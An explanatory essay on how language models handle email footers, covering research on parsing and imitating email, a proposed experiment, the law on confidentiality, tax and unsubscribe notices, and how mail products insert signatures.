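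*Advanced Messaging Platform (AMP)* (Kaur, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) compared two language models with an older program at JPMorgan, the American bank, on 200 hand-labelled emails. Each system had to separate the newest message from any earlier ones, divide it into segments, and label each segment as a greeting, body text, signature, disclaimer, table or image.

| | Older program | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
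|---|---|---|---|
| Emails processed entirely correctly | 59% | 10% | 6% |
| Emails with output in a usable format | 200 | 56 | 65 |
| Share of usable outputs with every label correct | 63.5% | 71% | 63% |
| Average time per email | 0.11 seconds | 73.3 seconds | 365.5 seconds |

(The paper elsewhere gives 11% as Qwen's share of usable outputs, but its detailed count of failures fits 65 emails.)

The language models did much worse overall, but many of their failures had nothing to do with recognising a footer. Dozens of long emails did not fit in the computer's memory. Llama spoiled 46 outputs by adding remarks such as "Here is the parsed output", and 35 of those would otherwise have been in a valid format. Qwen filled 89 outputs with repetitions of a fragment of the email's code. When their output was usable, the models labelled segments about as accurately as the older program, although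 the emails they could handle were probably shorter and easier.

Both models are small and date from 2024, and the bank did not test larger ones, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to how well a leading model in 2026 would label a notice. A fairer test would also ask for only a line number and a label, which would give the model fewer chances to break the format than copying out the whole email. In *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025), models identified the main text of a web page by line number, which prevented them from inventing text.

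Even a perfect score on JPMorgan's test would not show that a model could identify who wrote each line, because the prompt defined signatures and disclaimers by their content. A signature was text giving the sender's contact details, and a disclaimer was any form of disclaimer. The older program's most common error in dividing up emails was to treat disclaimers as signatures. This did no harm at the bank, where later steps used only the body of the email. It would be a serious error in a test of authorship, because Anna wrote her signature and her employer wrote the notice.

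Developers who clean web pages for training data also group text by its usefulness. *ReScraper* (2026) prompts a Qwen model to delete advertisements, navigation menus, gambling spam and gibberish, and to keep the rest word for word. A website's software generates the menus and a person may have written the spam, but neither is good training data.

### Explaining where it came from

There seems to be no published test of whether models can explain how a footer got into an email. The closest is a benchmark by Derek Willis, who collects political fundraising emails. *Political Email Extraction Leaderboard* (Willison, 2025) explains that a model must read the disclaimer in each of 1,000 emails and name the committee that paid for the email. The answer follows the words "Paid for by", so the model only has to find and copy it. A confidentiality notice may name the firm, but it doesn't mention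 the mail server that added it, so a model would have to infer that from other evidence.

Asking a model about "Sent from my iPhone" would be too easy a test, because many web pages explain that the phone adds this line and how to remove it, so the model could answer from memory. A better test would put an invented line, such as "Composed on a Brellin Slate", under thirty emails from people who otherwise write quite differently. Identical wording in all thirty would suggest that a program had added the line. In a second set of emails, the line's wording and spelling could vary, as they do when people type. A model that can reason about where text comes from should explain the two sets differently, even though it has never seen the line before.

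Sometimes a model should answer that the text alone doesn't show whether software wrote the line, as with Bosker's device line or David Tear's footer. A model that confidently attributes every device line to a phone will usually be right, but it will be wrong when a person typed the line, as Bosker did.

### Copying a person's style

Studies of style imitation come closer to showing how a model acts, because the model has to write the email. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) set out to build an assistant that runs on a person's own computer and writes in that person's style. They first had a model turn each of the person's old emails into a short instruction, such as "Write an email to Cheryl saying that the proposal looks good". They then trained the model to reproduce the original email from the instruction.

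The paper prints drafts from models trained on different people's emails. One instruction was to tell two recipients about free afternoons and ask them to suggest a time. Llama without personal training ended its draft with "Best regards" and "[Your Name]". The model trained on David's emails ended with "Best regards, David", and Kay's ended with "Thanks, Kay". Sara's and Tana's models added no sign-off. On the next instruction, Sara's model ended with "Thanks, Sara", but Tana's again added no sign-off.

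This suggests that the models learned how often each person signs off, as well as the words they usually use. The names are weaker evidence, because the researchers' standard prompt included the user's name. One draft printed under Kay's name ends with "Best, Jeff". Jeff was another Enron employee in the study, so the draft may have come from the wrong model, or Kay's model may have made a mistake.

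These endings are sign-offs, which people normally type. The drafts for those two instructions contain no phone numbers, job titles, device lines or notices. Panza trains on emails the user has sent, which may make some of these less likely. Anna's sent mail, for example, would probably include her personal signature and "Sent from my iPhone" every time but never her employer's notice, which the server adds later. If a model trained on that mail left the notice out of her drafts, that would not show that it had learned the server would add one.

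Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, measured how closely a much newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, imitated eight Enron users. The model wrote replies on their behalf, and the researchers compared 216 of these with the real replies on 20 features of style. Sixteen are measurements such as sentence length, and the other four are whether the reply has a greeting, addresses the recipient directly, has a closing and includes a signature. Each feature has a value between 0 and 1, and the error is the average squared difference across all 20.

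The average error was 0.096 with no examples of the user's writing and 0.051 when the prompt included up to three of the user's past exchanges. Getting one yes-or-no feature wrong adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the error for that email, so the improvement is as large as if the model had corrected one such feature in nine emails out of ten. Signatures could account for much of the improvement or none of it, because Hong and Li do not report them separately.

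Their own system, TRACE, records whether each of the user's earlier replies had a signature or footer, along with the user's vocabulary and other habits. It uses this history to predict how the user will write to the same person next, so it treats a footer as part of the user's style even if a phone or server added it.

A name in the sign-off could also distort tests of who wrote an email. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) used two programs to try to identify the person whose style a model was imitating. For GPT-4o's imitations of Enron emails, that person was among the programs' top five guesses 29% of the time when GPT-4o was given no examples of their writing, and 60% when it was given five. On one set of news articles, the examples raised the figure only from 84% to 87%. If the Enron examples included names, GPT-4o could have made the person much easier to identify just by copying the name.

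### What would the model do if it knew?

Three hypotheses could explain why a draft includes or omits a device line or notice. They make different predictions about when the text should appear.

Under the *choice* hypothesis, the model treats the text as something a writer decides to include, so how often it appears should depend on the sender's situation. A device line would be more common when the sender is on a phone than at a desk, and a confidentiality notice would be more common when a solicitor writes to a client than when someone writes to a friend.

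Under the *copying* hypothesis, the model reproduces software residue without recognising it. It should therefore add residue when it sees surface cues that accompanied the residue in the training data. These might be "From:" and "Subject:" lines at the top, or a date after the iPhone's release in 2007. The model could add a device line to any text with those cues, even a letter that someone will print and post.

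Under the *recognition* hypothesis, the model knows that a program normally adds the text, so it leaves the line to that program. Here are the predictions for "Sent from my iPhone":

| What the user asks for | Choice | Copying | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email from a phone, without header lines | More often | Less often | Almost never |
| An email from a desk, with header lines | Less often | More often | Almost never |
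| A printed letter written on a phone, with header lines | Almost never | More often | Almost never |

The same model might add confidentiality notices to emails it drafts for solicitors, because they are customary in the profession, but omit lines such as "Sent from my iPhone" because the phone adds them. A test therefore needs to count each kind of text separately.

Emails sent from phones ended with device lines more often than emails sent from desks, and a model could learn this pattern from its training data without representing people as making choices. Counts showing that the line follows the sender's situation would therefore rule out simple copying from header lines, but they would not show that the model takes into account what a writer wants.

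### A proposed experiment

No one appears to have tested these predictions. The following experiment is a proposal, and all its results are invented.

Researchers would write 200 everyday tasks, such as telling a landlord about a broken boiler or asking a client for a document. They would prepare each task in 12 versions, by combining:

- a sender on a phone or at a desk;
- a solicitor writing professionally or a person writing to a friend;
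- a plain request for an email, a request for an email with header lines already filled in, or a request for a printed letter with the same lines at the top.

A model would write one draft for each version, 2,400 in all. The tasks would have to suit both kinds of sender, so "tell Tom that the meeting has moved to Monday" would work better than a request for legal advice.

The wording needs care, because "I'm on my phone" describes the situation but also puts the word "phone" in the prompt, and that word alone could trigger a device line. To separate the two, the desk version might say "I've left my phone at home, so I'm at the office computer", while the phone version could say that the sender is typing with one thumb on a crowded train. If the device line appeared more often in the desk version, the model would probably be responding to the word and not to the situation.

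People who don't know which version produced a draft would then count device lines, notices and personal signatures, with placeholders such as "[Your Name]" counted separately. The researchers should also keep the temperature fixed.

Suppose that 60 of 200 phone emails end with a device line, compared with 20 of 200 desk emails. The rates are $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_2 = 0.10$, a difference of 20 percentage points. With $n$ drafts in each group, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

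$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With $n = 200$, the square root is about 0.039, so the interval is 20 points plus or minus 7.6, or about 12 to 28. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a difference. With 50 drafts in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 5 to 35 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large.

The formula treats all the drafts as independent, but the same tasks appear in both groups, so comparing the two versions of each task would usually give a narrower interval. Using different tasks matters more than generating many drafts. Two hundred drafts about one broken boiler would show precisely how the model handles that task, but little about how it writes emails in general.

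A 20-point difference between phone and desk would support the choice hypothesis, but the researchers would still need to check the letters. If 30% of the letters written on a phone also ended with "Sent from my iPhone", the model would be responding to the phone even though the recipient will get a sheet of paper. If adding header lines made the same difference for people at desks as on phones, that would support copying. Both effects could appear together, and their sizes would then be more informative than a verdict for one hypothesis.

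### Why an absence is hard to interpret

Current assistants may well write no device lines in this experiment. The recognition hypothesis predicts this, but post-training could produce the same result by teaching the model to stop after the sign-off.

Another pair of requests could help distinguish recognition from a general habit of omitting footers. Both would say that Anna's firm requires a confidentiality notice on emails to clients. The first would add that the mail server attaches it automatically, and the second that the server has stopped attaching it this week. A model that takes into account what the server adds should leave the notice out of the first draft and write one in the second. A model that omits all footers would leave it out of both, and one that treats the notice as part of a proper business email would probably include it in both. This tests whether a model can use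 information about the mail server when given it, but doesn't show that the model would think of the server unprompted.

Researchers could also measure probabilities instead of examining finished drafts. With an open model, they can supply the email up to "Regards, Anna" and calculate the probability that "Sent from my" comes next. If it were 1 in 1,000 for emails and 1 in 100,000 for printed letters, two hundred drafts of each would probably contain no device lines, even though the model would be a hundred times more likely to add one to an email. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same text could show whether post-training lowered the probability everywhere or mainly where the line makes no sense.

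Instructions in the prompt can also hide a model's habits. *CounterPersona* (2026), which uses synthetic emails to make a person's style harder to imitate, includes a prompt with an instruction not to put a signature in the body. Commercial assistants can have similar instructions that users don't see, so the experiment should access the model directly, with no instructions except the request. It should also leave out earlier emails, because the model could copy a footer from them.

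A separate test of imitation could use past emails. The researchers could give the model ten of Anna's emails, six from her phone with a device line and four from her laptop without one, and ask for an eleventh from her laptop. Copying her overall habit would put the line in about 60% of drafts. A model that had inferred that the line depends on the device would leave it out, and should be more likely to include it when the eleventh email comes from her phone.

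Asking a model why it ended a draft as it did may not reveal what caused the line to appear, because the model writes its answer after the draft, by the same process of predicting text. A model that has learned from web pages that phones add "Sent from my iPhone" could state that fact when asked and still write the line in a letter.

Researchers can use the experiment to check such explanations. Suppose header lines raise the rate of device lines from 10% to 30%, but the model's explanation is always that the sender seemed to be in a hurry. That explanation would omit something that affected the drafts. Researchers could also ask the model beforehand whether a device line belongs in a printed letter, then compare its answer with the letters it writes.

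## What becomes false or useless when a model writes the footer itself?

A language model can copy a footer exactly without supplying what made it work in ordinary email, such as a client's right to secrecy or a server that removes people from a mailing list. Other footers need only correct wording. The company details that British law requires in business emails are presumably just as good if a model writes them correctly, and a personal signature also works if its details are right. If the model invents the sender's phone number, the recipient may ring a stranger. "[Your Name]" and a blank for the number would be safer, because the sender can see that they need filling in.

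### Confidentiality notices

In AUT's *What is the effect of email disclaimers?*, a legal academic named Beever points out that a notice like the one on Anna's email is not strictly a disclaimer, which protects an author from being sued by people who relied on what she wrote. The notice is meant to create something like a contract with the recipient.

A confidentiality notice seldom binds the recipient, because a contract needs the agreement of both parties. Ryan Calo of Stanford Law School, quoted in Filevine's *The Truth About Email Disclaimers*, says that receiving a message does not mean agreeing to keep it secret. A stranger who reaches the notice at the bottom has probably read the email already. In Calo's view, the usual effect is just "to put you on notice".

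A confidentiality notice can still matter if the recipient already has a duty to protect the information. Suppose the contractor has signed an agreement to keep Harrow & Pike's plans secret. The agreement binds him, and the notice might help to show that he knew the agreement covered a particular floor plan.

A notice may also help to protect *attorney-client privilege*, which lets a client withhold confidential discussions with a lawyer from an opponent in court. *Scott v Beth Israel Med. Ctr. Inc* (2007), a decision of a New York trial court, shows the limits of that help. Norman Scott ran the orthopaedics department of a hospital that had promised him $14 million in severance pay if it dismissed him without cause. He used his work address to email his lawyers about his dispute with the hospital. The hospital's policy banned personal use of its email system and let the hospital read anything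 on it.

Judge Ramos compared this policy to having the employer "looking over your shoulder" and concluded that Scott had not written to his lawyers in confidence. Every email from the lawyers ended with a confidentiality notice, but Ramos held that the notice could not create a right to confidentiality "out of whole cloth", though it might protect a privilege that already existed. He also said a standard notice was not a reasonable precaution when a client's secrets were at risk.

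Using an employer's email system does not always destroy attorney-client privilege. Pileggi (2019), in *Attorney/Client Privilege Applies to Email Sent on Company Server*, reports a Delaware decision that, on the facts of that case, upheld the privilege for a message sent from a company address.

Lawyers have several reasons to keep using notices. In 2017, the American Bar Association advised its members to label confidential messages to clients, so that anyone who received one by accident would know it was confidential. LawNext (2017) reports that the association said a disclaimer at the end could be enough if it was "accurate and appropriate for the communication". In a 2011 Georgia case described in Talkov Law's *Email Disclaimers*, the court treated the lack of a notice as evidence that a company had not meant its customer list to be confidential. A health lawyer quoted by Lifehacker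 says that a notice can at least show what the sender intended. OTP's *Confidentiality Warnings And Other Disclaimers in E-Mails*, a law firm's guide, adds that notices cost nothing and may deter people from taking legal action.

The main argument against confidentiality notices concerns those added to every message. ABA Journal's *As Email Disclaimers Proliferate, Some Lawyers Say They Are Unenforceable* quotes James Merklinger of the Association of Corporate Counsel as saying that a company can hardly claim to have a system for protecting secrets if it also marks a takeaway order as confidential. FindLaw's *That Disclaimer at Bottom of Your Email is Unenforceable, Lawyers Say* (2012) makes the same point about a lawyer's emails to her mother. Herrin (2015), writing on a mailing list for network engineers, argued that a notice on a message to a public list shows that the sender "doesn't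 mean it". He cited no case, but his reasoning is close to Merklinger's.

Supporters and critics of confidentiality notices could both accept a notice that lawyers add only to messages that need it. A server can approximate this with a rule, such as adding the notice only to mail from the legal department. A model has to decide based on the request, which may leave out whether the recipient is a client or the matter is confidential.

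A notice that a model writes may have much the same legal effect as one that a server adds, since Ramos's reasoning did not depend on how the notice got into the email. It might even be better evidence of what the sender intended, because Anna can see it in the draft and delete it. But it would be worse evidence of a consistent practice. If a model adds a notice to 70% of the emails it drafts for a law firm, an opponent could cite the Georgia case to argue that the firm did not intend the other 30% to be confidential.

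Some notices also state that the email cannot form a contract. Talkov Law reports that one court accepted such a statement as evidence that the sender had not meant to make a binding agreement. Such a statement is not decisive, and a Scottish court found in 2009 that a contract existed despite a standard disclaimer. But if a model copied one into Anna's acceptance of the contractor's price, either side could use it to argue for backing out, even though nobody at Harrow & Pike had chosen to include it.

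### The American tax notice

*Circular 230* is the US Treasury's set of rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent people before the Internal Revenue Service. In 2004 the Treasury added detailed rules, in section 10.35, for "covered opinions". These included advice about certain known types of tax-avoidance scheme and some other advice that had tax avoidance as a significant purpose. An adviser who gave a covered opinion had to set out the relevant facts, apply the law to them and state a conclusion.

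Advisers could avoid these rules for much of their work by stating prominently that the client could not rely on the advice for protection against penalties. A taxpayer who followed professional advice in good faith can sometimes escape a penalty. According to the Journal of Accountancy, most advisers added the statement to everything they wrote, including emails, as a precaution. The disclaimer was mostly a way to avoid more demanding requirements, though the law firm Cades Schutte recalled it as a requirement itself.

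The blanket notice saved a lot of work. An adviser could spend many hours deciding whether a piece of advice was a covered opinion, according to the government, but a mail server could add the footer to every message automatically. The accounting firm GRF (2014) gives the example of a tax lawyer whose email asking to move lunch from 12:30 to 1 pm ends with a notice about written tax advice. Taxgirl's *A Reminder To Ditch The Disclaimer This Tax Season* (2015) mentions a firm that attached a 412-word explanation to its 159-word disclaimer.

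The Treasury abolished the covered-opinion rules on 12 June 2014 and replaced them with a single standard for all written advice on federal tax. It explained the change in *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014), published in the Federal Register. Commenters on the proposal agreed that the old rules had led advisers to put disclaimers on most of what they wrote, even when it contained no tax advice. The Treasury and the IRS expected the change to "eliminate the use of a Circular 230 disclaimer in email and other writings", though one commenter had predicted that its use would increase. The new rules did not ban disclaimers, and advisers could still describe the limits of their advice if the description was reasonable and accurate.

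The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility planned to send letters asking advisers to stop using the notice, CPA Practice Advisor (2014) reported that month. Taxgirl was still reminding them in January 2015.

Advisers could delete the notice from their settings, but it stayed in the emails they had already sent. A tax lawyer's mail from 2009 would give a model many examples of messages ending with the notice, but no indication that the rule behind the notice would end in 2014. The Enron emails predate the notice. The Gmane mailing lists cover the whole period in which it had a purpose, but lists about software probably include few messages from tax lawyers.

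Removing duplicates would help only partly, because each firm may have worded its notice slightly differently. A model also trained on articles about the change might still write the notice at the end of an accountant's email, because so many of those emails ended with it. Apparently nobody has tested whether current models do this. The notice would no longer exempt the advice from anything, because the single standard applies with or without it. Any version that cites a current IRS requirement would be false, and a client who believed it might wrongly think she could not rely on the advice.

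### Unsubscribe footers

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop in Ohio asks a model for an email announcing a sale. The model ends the draft with a made-up "Unsubscribe" link and street address. The email appears to comply with the law but does not.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the CAN-SPAM Act, which covers any email whose main purpose is to advertise a product or service, even if it goes to only one customer. The sender must clearly identify the email as an advertisement, explain how to opt out of future ones, and include their valid postal address, which can be a registered post office box.

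The statute requires a "functioning" way to opt out, according to a summary in the Federal Register (2008). The FTC says the opt-out method must be able to process requests for at least 30 days after the email goes out, and the sender must act on each request within 10 business days. The sender can't charge a fee, ask for personal details beyond an email address, or make people do more than reply to an email or visit a single web page. Each email that breaks the law can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

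The shop's owner could make some model-written footers work. She can replace the invented address with her own. If the draft had instead ended with "Reply with 'unsubscribe' and we will remove you", she could keep that promise by reading the replies and updating her list by hand. But an invented unsubscribe link works only if the page exists and is connected to her list.

An unsubscribe footer is pointless in ordinary correspondence. Anna's email to Tom about the floor plan doesn't advertise anything, and the law exempts messages about an existing transaction from most of its requirements. The footer might also make Tom wonder whether he was on a mailing list.

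Large mail providers have added their own technical requirements, which rely on a method that Levine and Herkula (2017) describe in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*. The method was meant to solve a problem with unsubscribe links in an email's *header*, the part that holds technical information such as the sender's address. Anti-spam software often opens every link in a header to check it, which could unsubscribe people who had not asked to leave. Senders therefore added a confirmation page, so unsubscribing took more than one click.

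The newer method, also called RFC 8058, avoids this by making an unsubscribe request look different from an automatic check:

1. The sender puts two lines in the header. One contains a secure web link that identifies both the recipient and the list. The other marks the link as suitable for one-click unsubscribing.
2. The sender's mail system adds a *DKIM signature*, a cryptographic code covering both lines, which the recipient's provider can check.
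3. When the recipient asks to leave, the provider sends a POST request to the link. Browsers use this type of request to submit a form, whereas a program that merely opens a link normally sends a different type.
4. The sender's server takes the recipient off the list without asking for confirmation.

The unsubscribe link should contain a code that is hard to forge, so that outsiders can't remove other people from the list. A model could write two header lines that look right, but it could not produce a code that the sender's server would recognise, or a valid cryptographic signature without the sender's secret key.

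Google's requirements apply to *bulk senders*, meaning anyone who has ever sent about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require bulk senders' marketing messages to support one-click unsubscribing and include a clearly visible unsubscribe link in the body. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* has much the same rules, but also accepts a header that unsubscribes people by email. Palisade, an email vendor, confirmed that Yahoo's unsubscribe rules were still in place in July 2026.

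| | CAN-SPAM | Google, for bulk senders | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people can leave | Working reply address or web page | One-click header, plus a link in the body | Unsubscribe header, plus a link in the body |
| Time allowed for removal | 10 business days | 48 hours | 2 days |
| Consequence of ignoring the rule | Penalty of up to $53,088 per email | No help with delivery problems | Possible delivery problems |

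Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) reported that Gmail's requirements had not changed, but that from November 2025 Gmail would temporarily or permanently reject more of the mail that broke them. However, Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* still states that Google does not automatically reject a message or treat it as spam for lacking a one-click header, although the sender loses access to help with delivery problems. The FAQ also states that Google does not search the body for a link to make up for a missing header, so even a genuine link in the footer would not meet the one-click rule.

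An invented link could harm the sender in another way. Levine and Herkula note that people who find it hard to unsubscribe may report the messages as junk instead. Google tells senders to keep such reports below 0.1% and never to let them reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages, 0.3% is 15 reports, so a few frustrated customers could make the shop's later emails harder to deliver.

### Device lines and virus scans

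"Sent from my iPhone" and "This email has been scanned for viruses" are factual claims. A phone adds the first to messages sent from it, and a security program adds the second after checking a message. A model that writes either line in a draft has no such basis for the claim, because nobody has sent or scanned the draft yet.

The line might still turn out to be true. Anna could copy the draft to her iPhone and send it from there, though the phone would probably add a second copy of the line. Her employer's server might scan all outgoing mail, so the message would have been scanned by the time Tom read it. But the model would have written the same words if she had used a laptop or the server had scanned nothing, so Tom could learn nothing from them.

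False lines also make the genuine ones less informative. Suppose that half of Tom's emails come from phones, and that a device line appears on 60% of those and on 1% of the emails from computers. An email with the line then has a 98% chance of having come from a phone:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.98$$

If models wrote the line in enough drafts to raise the 1% to 10%, the chance would fall to 86%. If they raised it to 60%, Tom could learn nothing about the device from the line. These figures are invented, but the same calculation applies to a line about a virus scan.

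Provider taglines can mislead too. If a model copied Hotmail's tagline into a draft, the email would imply a recommendation from someone who might never have had a Hotmail account.

### Would anyone be misled?

Most readers probably pay little attention to footers. Taxgirl says nobody read the tax notice, and the ABA Journal reports that most recipients did not notice the satirical disclaimer that James Sinclair, a law graduate, put on his emails. A columnist in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, compares disclaimers to the extra brake light that American cars have had to carry since 1986. Early studies found that the light helped the drivers behind react faster, but later ones found that the benefit disappeared once drivers were used to it. These are anecdotes and an analogy, but they fit the small effects Morgan found when he added "Sent from my iPhone" to a colleague's reply.

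In most emails, a false device line or a needless notice probably does little harm, because a reader who ignores the footer can't be misled by it. These errors can matter when someone has a reason to use the information. A customer looks for the unsubscribe link when she wants the emails to stop. A client may reread a tax notice when the IRS proposes a penalty, and two companies in a dispute may study a sentence about binding offers that neither had noticed.

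The line about viruses is probably the most dangerous one to copy. A false statement that the email is safe could persuade someone who is unsure about an unexpected attachment to open it. Even a genuine line is weak protection, because a criminal can type the same words. The false device line matters less, since it usually just makes Tom too forgiving of Anna's typing errors. It could matter more if they later disagreed about where she was when she wrote.

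Footers can also make large collections of email harder to search. In a lawsuit, lawyers may search for words such as "confidential" and "privileged" to find messages they should not hand over. CloudNine, which sells software for this work, warns that standard notices make such searches almost useless, because the searches return every email with a notice. Lawyers can set the software to ignore a company's notice if its wording is always the same. Notices written by a model could be harder to exclude, because the wording might change from one draft to the next.

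## How do email products keep the draft and the appended text apart?

Many of these errors would disappear if the model wrote only the message and left the rest to the software that normally adds it. Email products generally aim to have the model draft the body, the mail program insert the personal signature, and the employer's server add the notice. But each step can run without checking what is already in the email, so a signature can appear twice, go missing or carry old details.

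### Three signatures on one email

Suppose Anna is at her office computer, using Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft has built into its mail program Outlook. She opens a new message, and Outlook inserts her stored signature. She types a request, and Copilot writes a draft. According to Microsoft's instructions, she can ask for a different tone or length, choose "Keep it" when she is satisfied, and edit the text before she sends it. Harrow & Pike's server then adds the company's own text. If everything goes wrong, Tom receives an email that ends like this:

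> Regards,
> Anna
>
> Anna Keller
> Project Manager, Harrow & Pike Ltd
> [Phone number]
>
> Anna Keller
> Project Manager, Harrow & Pike Ltd
> 020 7946 0321
>
> Anna Keller, Senior Project Manager
> Harrow & Pike Ltd
> This email and any attachments are confidential and intended only for the addressee.

In this invented example, Copilot wrote everything up to and including "[Phone number]". Outlook added the next three lines from a template Anna wrote before her promotion. The server added the rest, taking her new job title from the company's directory. Anna could have deleted Outlook's signature because it was in the draft, but she never saw the one the server added.

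Some of these faults can occur without a language model. Opensense's *Fixing Duplicate Email Signatures in Google Workspace* (2025) explains that customers get two signatures if Gmail adds one while they write and Opensense's server adds another after they send the message. Turning off the Gmail signature fixes this. For employers who use Outlook, Symprex's *Disabling Outlook signatures in New Outlook and OWA* describes a setting that removes Outlook's signature feature for all staff or for chosen users.

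Signatures also go missing or end up in the wrong place. Bernier (2025), in *New Outlook Signatures Gone and Unable to have More than one signature*, reported that several colleagues found one morning that all their signatures were gone. In *Outlook for Mac inserts signatures at the very end*, a user complained that the signature on a reply appeared below the whole quoted conversation. In July 2026, Microsoft acknowledged in *Email signature edits are not saved in the new settings pane* that Outlook for Mac was losing people's changes, so old details can persist even after the sender has tried to correct them. Someone who notices that a signature is missing might ask the model to write one, and then send two once the mail program works again.

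### What Google removed from its training emails

Google's first email writing tools had little opportunity to add a signature. Smart Reply offered three short replies to a message, and Smart Compose suggested how to finish the sentence the user was typing.

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe how they prepared the training data, which came to 238 million messages. They discarded messages that were not in English and split the others into sentences and words. Three further steps affected the text at the end of an email:

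- They replaced rare words, personal names, web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers with special tokens.
- They removed quoted and forwarded messages.
- They removed greetings such as "Hi John" and closings such as "Best regards, Mary".

The researchers do not explain why they removed closings. They probably did so because the suggestions had to suit any user, and the name "Mary" would be wrong for most users. Replacing names and numbers also fits their privacy rules, which let engineers inspect only statistics about anonymised sentences that many people had used.

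The list from Kannan's team does not mention signature blocks, device lines or confidentiality notices. The program would have removed these too if it deleted everything below the closing, but the team do not specify how much it deleted. Google built its set of possible replies from the most frequent sentences in the emails, which could easily have included "Sent from my iPhone". The next stage was a better safeguard, because the researchers sorted sentences into groups by meaning, such as different ways of saying thanks, and human raters checked that each sentence belonged in its group. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version, which still chose its suggestions from a fixed set.

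Smart Compose had no fixed set of suggestions, so it depended more on clean data. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same cleaning steps, applied to English mail, left about 8 billion messages. The team also checked that the model had memorised only common phrases used by several people. This check protects a stranger's phone number, but a device line or a standard notice would pass it because many people use the same wording.

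Chen's team then gave each user a small personal model, trained on the mail that the user had sent in the past few months. Smart Compose combined its predictions with those of the shared model:

$$P_{\text{final}} = \alpha P_{\text{personal}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{shared}}$$

The suggestions were most accurate when $\alpha$ was 0.4, out of the values the researchers tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna's personal model gives "Regards" a probability of 50% after her last sentence, while the shared model has seen few closings and gives it 1%. The combined probability is $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.01$, or about 21%. A habit Google had removed from the shared data could therefore return through the personal model. The researchers list no cleaning steps for the personal data, and the words in a signature that the mail program added to all of Anna's sent mail would easily meet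 the minimum count for her personal vocabulary.

Newer tools, such as Gmail's "Help me write" and Copilot in Outlook, draft a whole email from a request. They can write anything that might come at the end of an email, because they aren't limited to choosing from a list of approved replies or finishing a sentence.

### Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail

Gmail adds the user's personal signature itself. Android Authority reports that Gmail's Android app now inserts the signature from the web version if the user has not set one on the phone. Previously, people who switched phones could send several emails before noticing that their signature was missing. According to Google's *Troubleshoot issues with Gmail signatures*, the signature in sent mail comes after two dashes, and Gmail may hide it until the user clicks on three dots, so it can seem to be missing.

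Gmail's "Help me write", which uses Google's Gemini model, can supply the sign-off. When a journalist tried it for *The Latest Gmail Update Includes 1 Risky AI Feature*, Gemini suggested closing with "Best,", which the journalist thought would sound cold to close colleagues. Since May 2026 the feature has been able to match the style of a user's earlier emails and take facts from Gmail and Google Drive, according to Devicebase's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcement. Earlier emails normally contain the user's signature, so Gemini may well see it, though it is unclear whether Google removes it first.

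In Outlook, users can set the sign-off through "Draft Instructions", a field for their standing preferences. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* gives an example that includes "sign emails with my first name". This suits the division of labour, since Copilot would write "Anna" and Outlook would add her full name and phone number. CIAOPS's *Outlook Draft Instructions vs Microsoft 365 Copilot Personalization* (2026), a consultant's guide, says that a request in the prompt overrides the Draft Instructions, which in turn override the user's general Copilot preferences. Ciurleviciute (2025), in *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you*, wrote that the settings had not worked as expected for a colleague, who wanted control over sign-offs among other things.

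*Copilot Drafting for Outlook breaking signatures* (scottdcc, 2024) reports that Copilot also corrupted company signatures already in colleagues' drafts and removed their images. Two other users reported the same problem. A forum member recommended a setting that locks the signature, but one of those two users couldn't find it. The damage doesn't prove that the model read the signature, because Outlook could have spoiled the formatting when it inserted the new text. The reports also predate a different way of drafting, with Copilot in a chat beside the message, which Microsoft began introducing in March 2026, according to itelio's *(Updated) Collaborate with Copilot in Outlook while drafting email*.

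Copilot can also leave stray code in emails. In April 2026, a Microsoft forum moderator answered a complaint from a user named Townsend, who had found styling code in the middle of an email reply. The code described how to display a "copilot-citation-indicator", a marker for a source, although the reply was a few lines of plain text with no citation. If such emails were included in future training data, a model could learn to reproduce the code, just as earlier models could learn Apple's device line.

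Apple Mail inserts the stored signature when a draft opens. In *Get rid of Siri AI’s aggressive writing controls in Mail*, Moren (2026) complains that macOS 27.2.1 put Siri's writing controls into a short reply, and that he could remove them only through settings designed for parental control. He does not report any trouble with his signature, and it is unclear whether Siri's tools read the signature already in the draft.

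### Mail sent through a connector

A *connector* lets an assistant or another outside program use someone's mail account. It may hand over a finished message without opening the usual writing window, so its maker has to decide where the signature comes from.

Firstsales, which sells a tool for sending sales emails, originally let its model write a sign-off and also added the signature from the sender's account, so recipients saw both. The model no longer writes a sign-off, and the account's signature is the only closing. Customers can switch off the signature for a particular campaign.

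According to Fyxer's *Why is my email signature being added automatically?*, Outlook users' employers may have software that adds a signature even to drafts written by Fyxer's assistant. Fyxer promises to detect an existing signature and avoid a duplicate. An ordinary program could make this check without showing the signature to the model.

Automated drafts can also contain an incomplete signature. Workalizer's *Flawless Signatures in Gemini Drafts* describes a case from a Google forum in which a Gemini workflow produced the right signature text but left a blank space instead of the image. The suggested explanation was that the image's address required a login, and another user solved the problem by moving the image to a public address. Workalizer also suggests, as a last resort, putting the whole signature in the prompt. The model would then have to copy the signature and could get a digit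 of the phone number wrong.

### An assistant trained on its user's mail

Panza, an assistant that Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained on each user's sent emails, learned the user's usual sign-offs. If a job title and phone number regularly followed the sign-off in those emails, Panza would learn to write them too.

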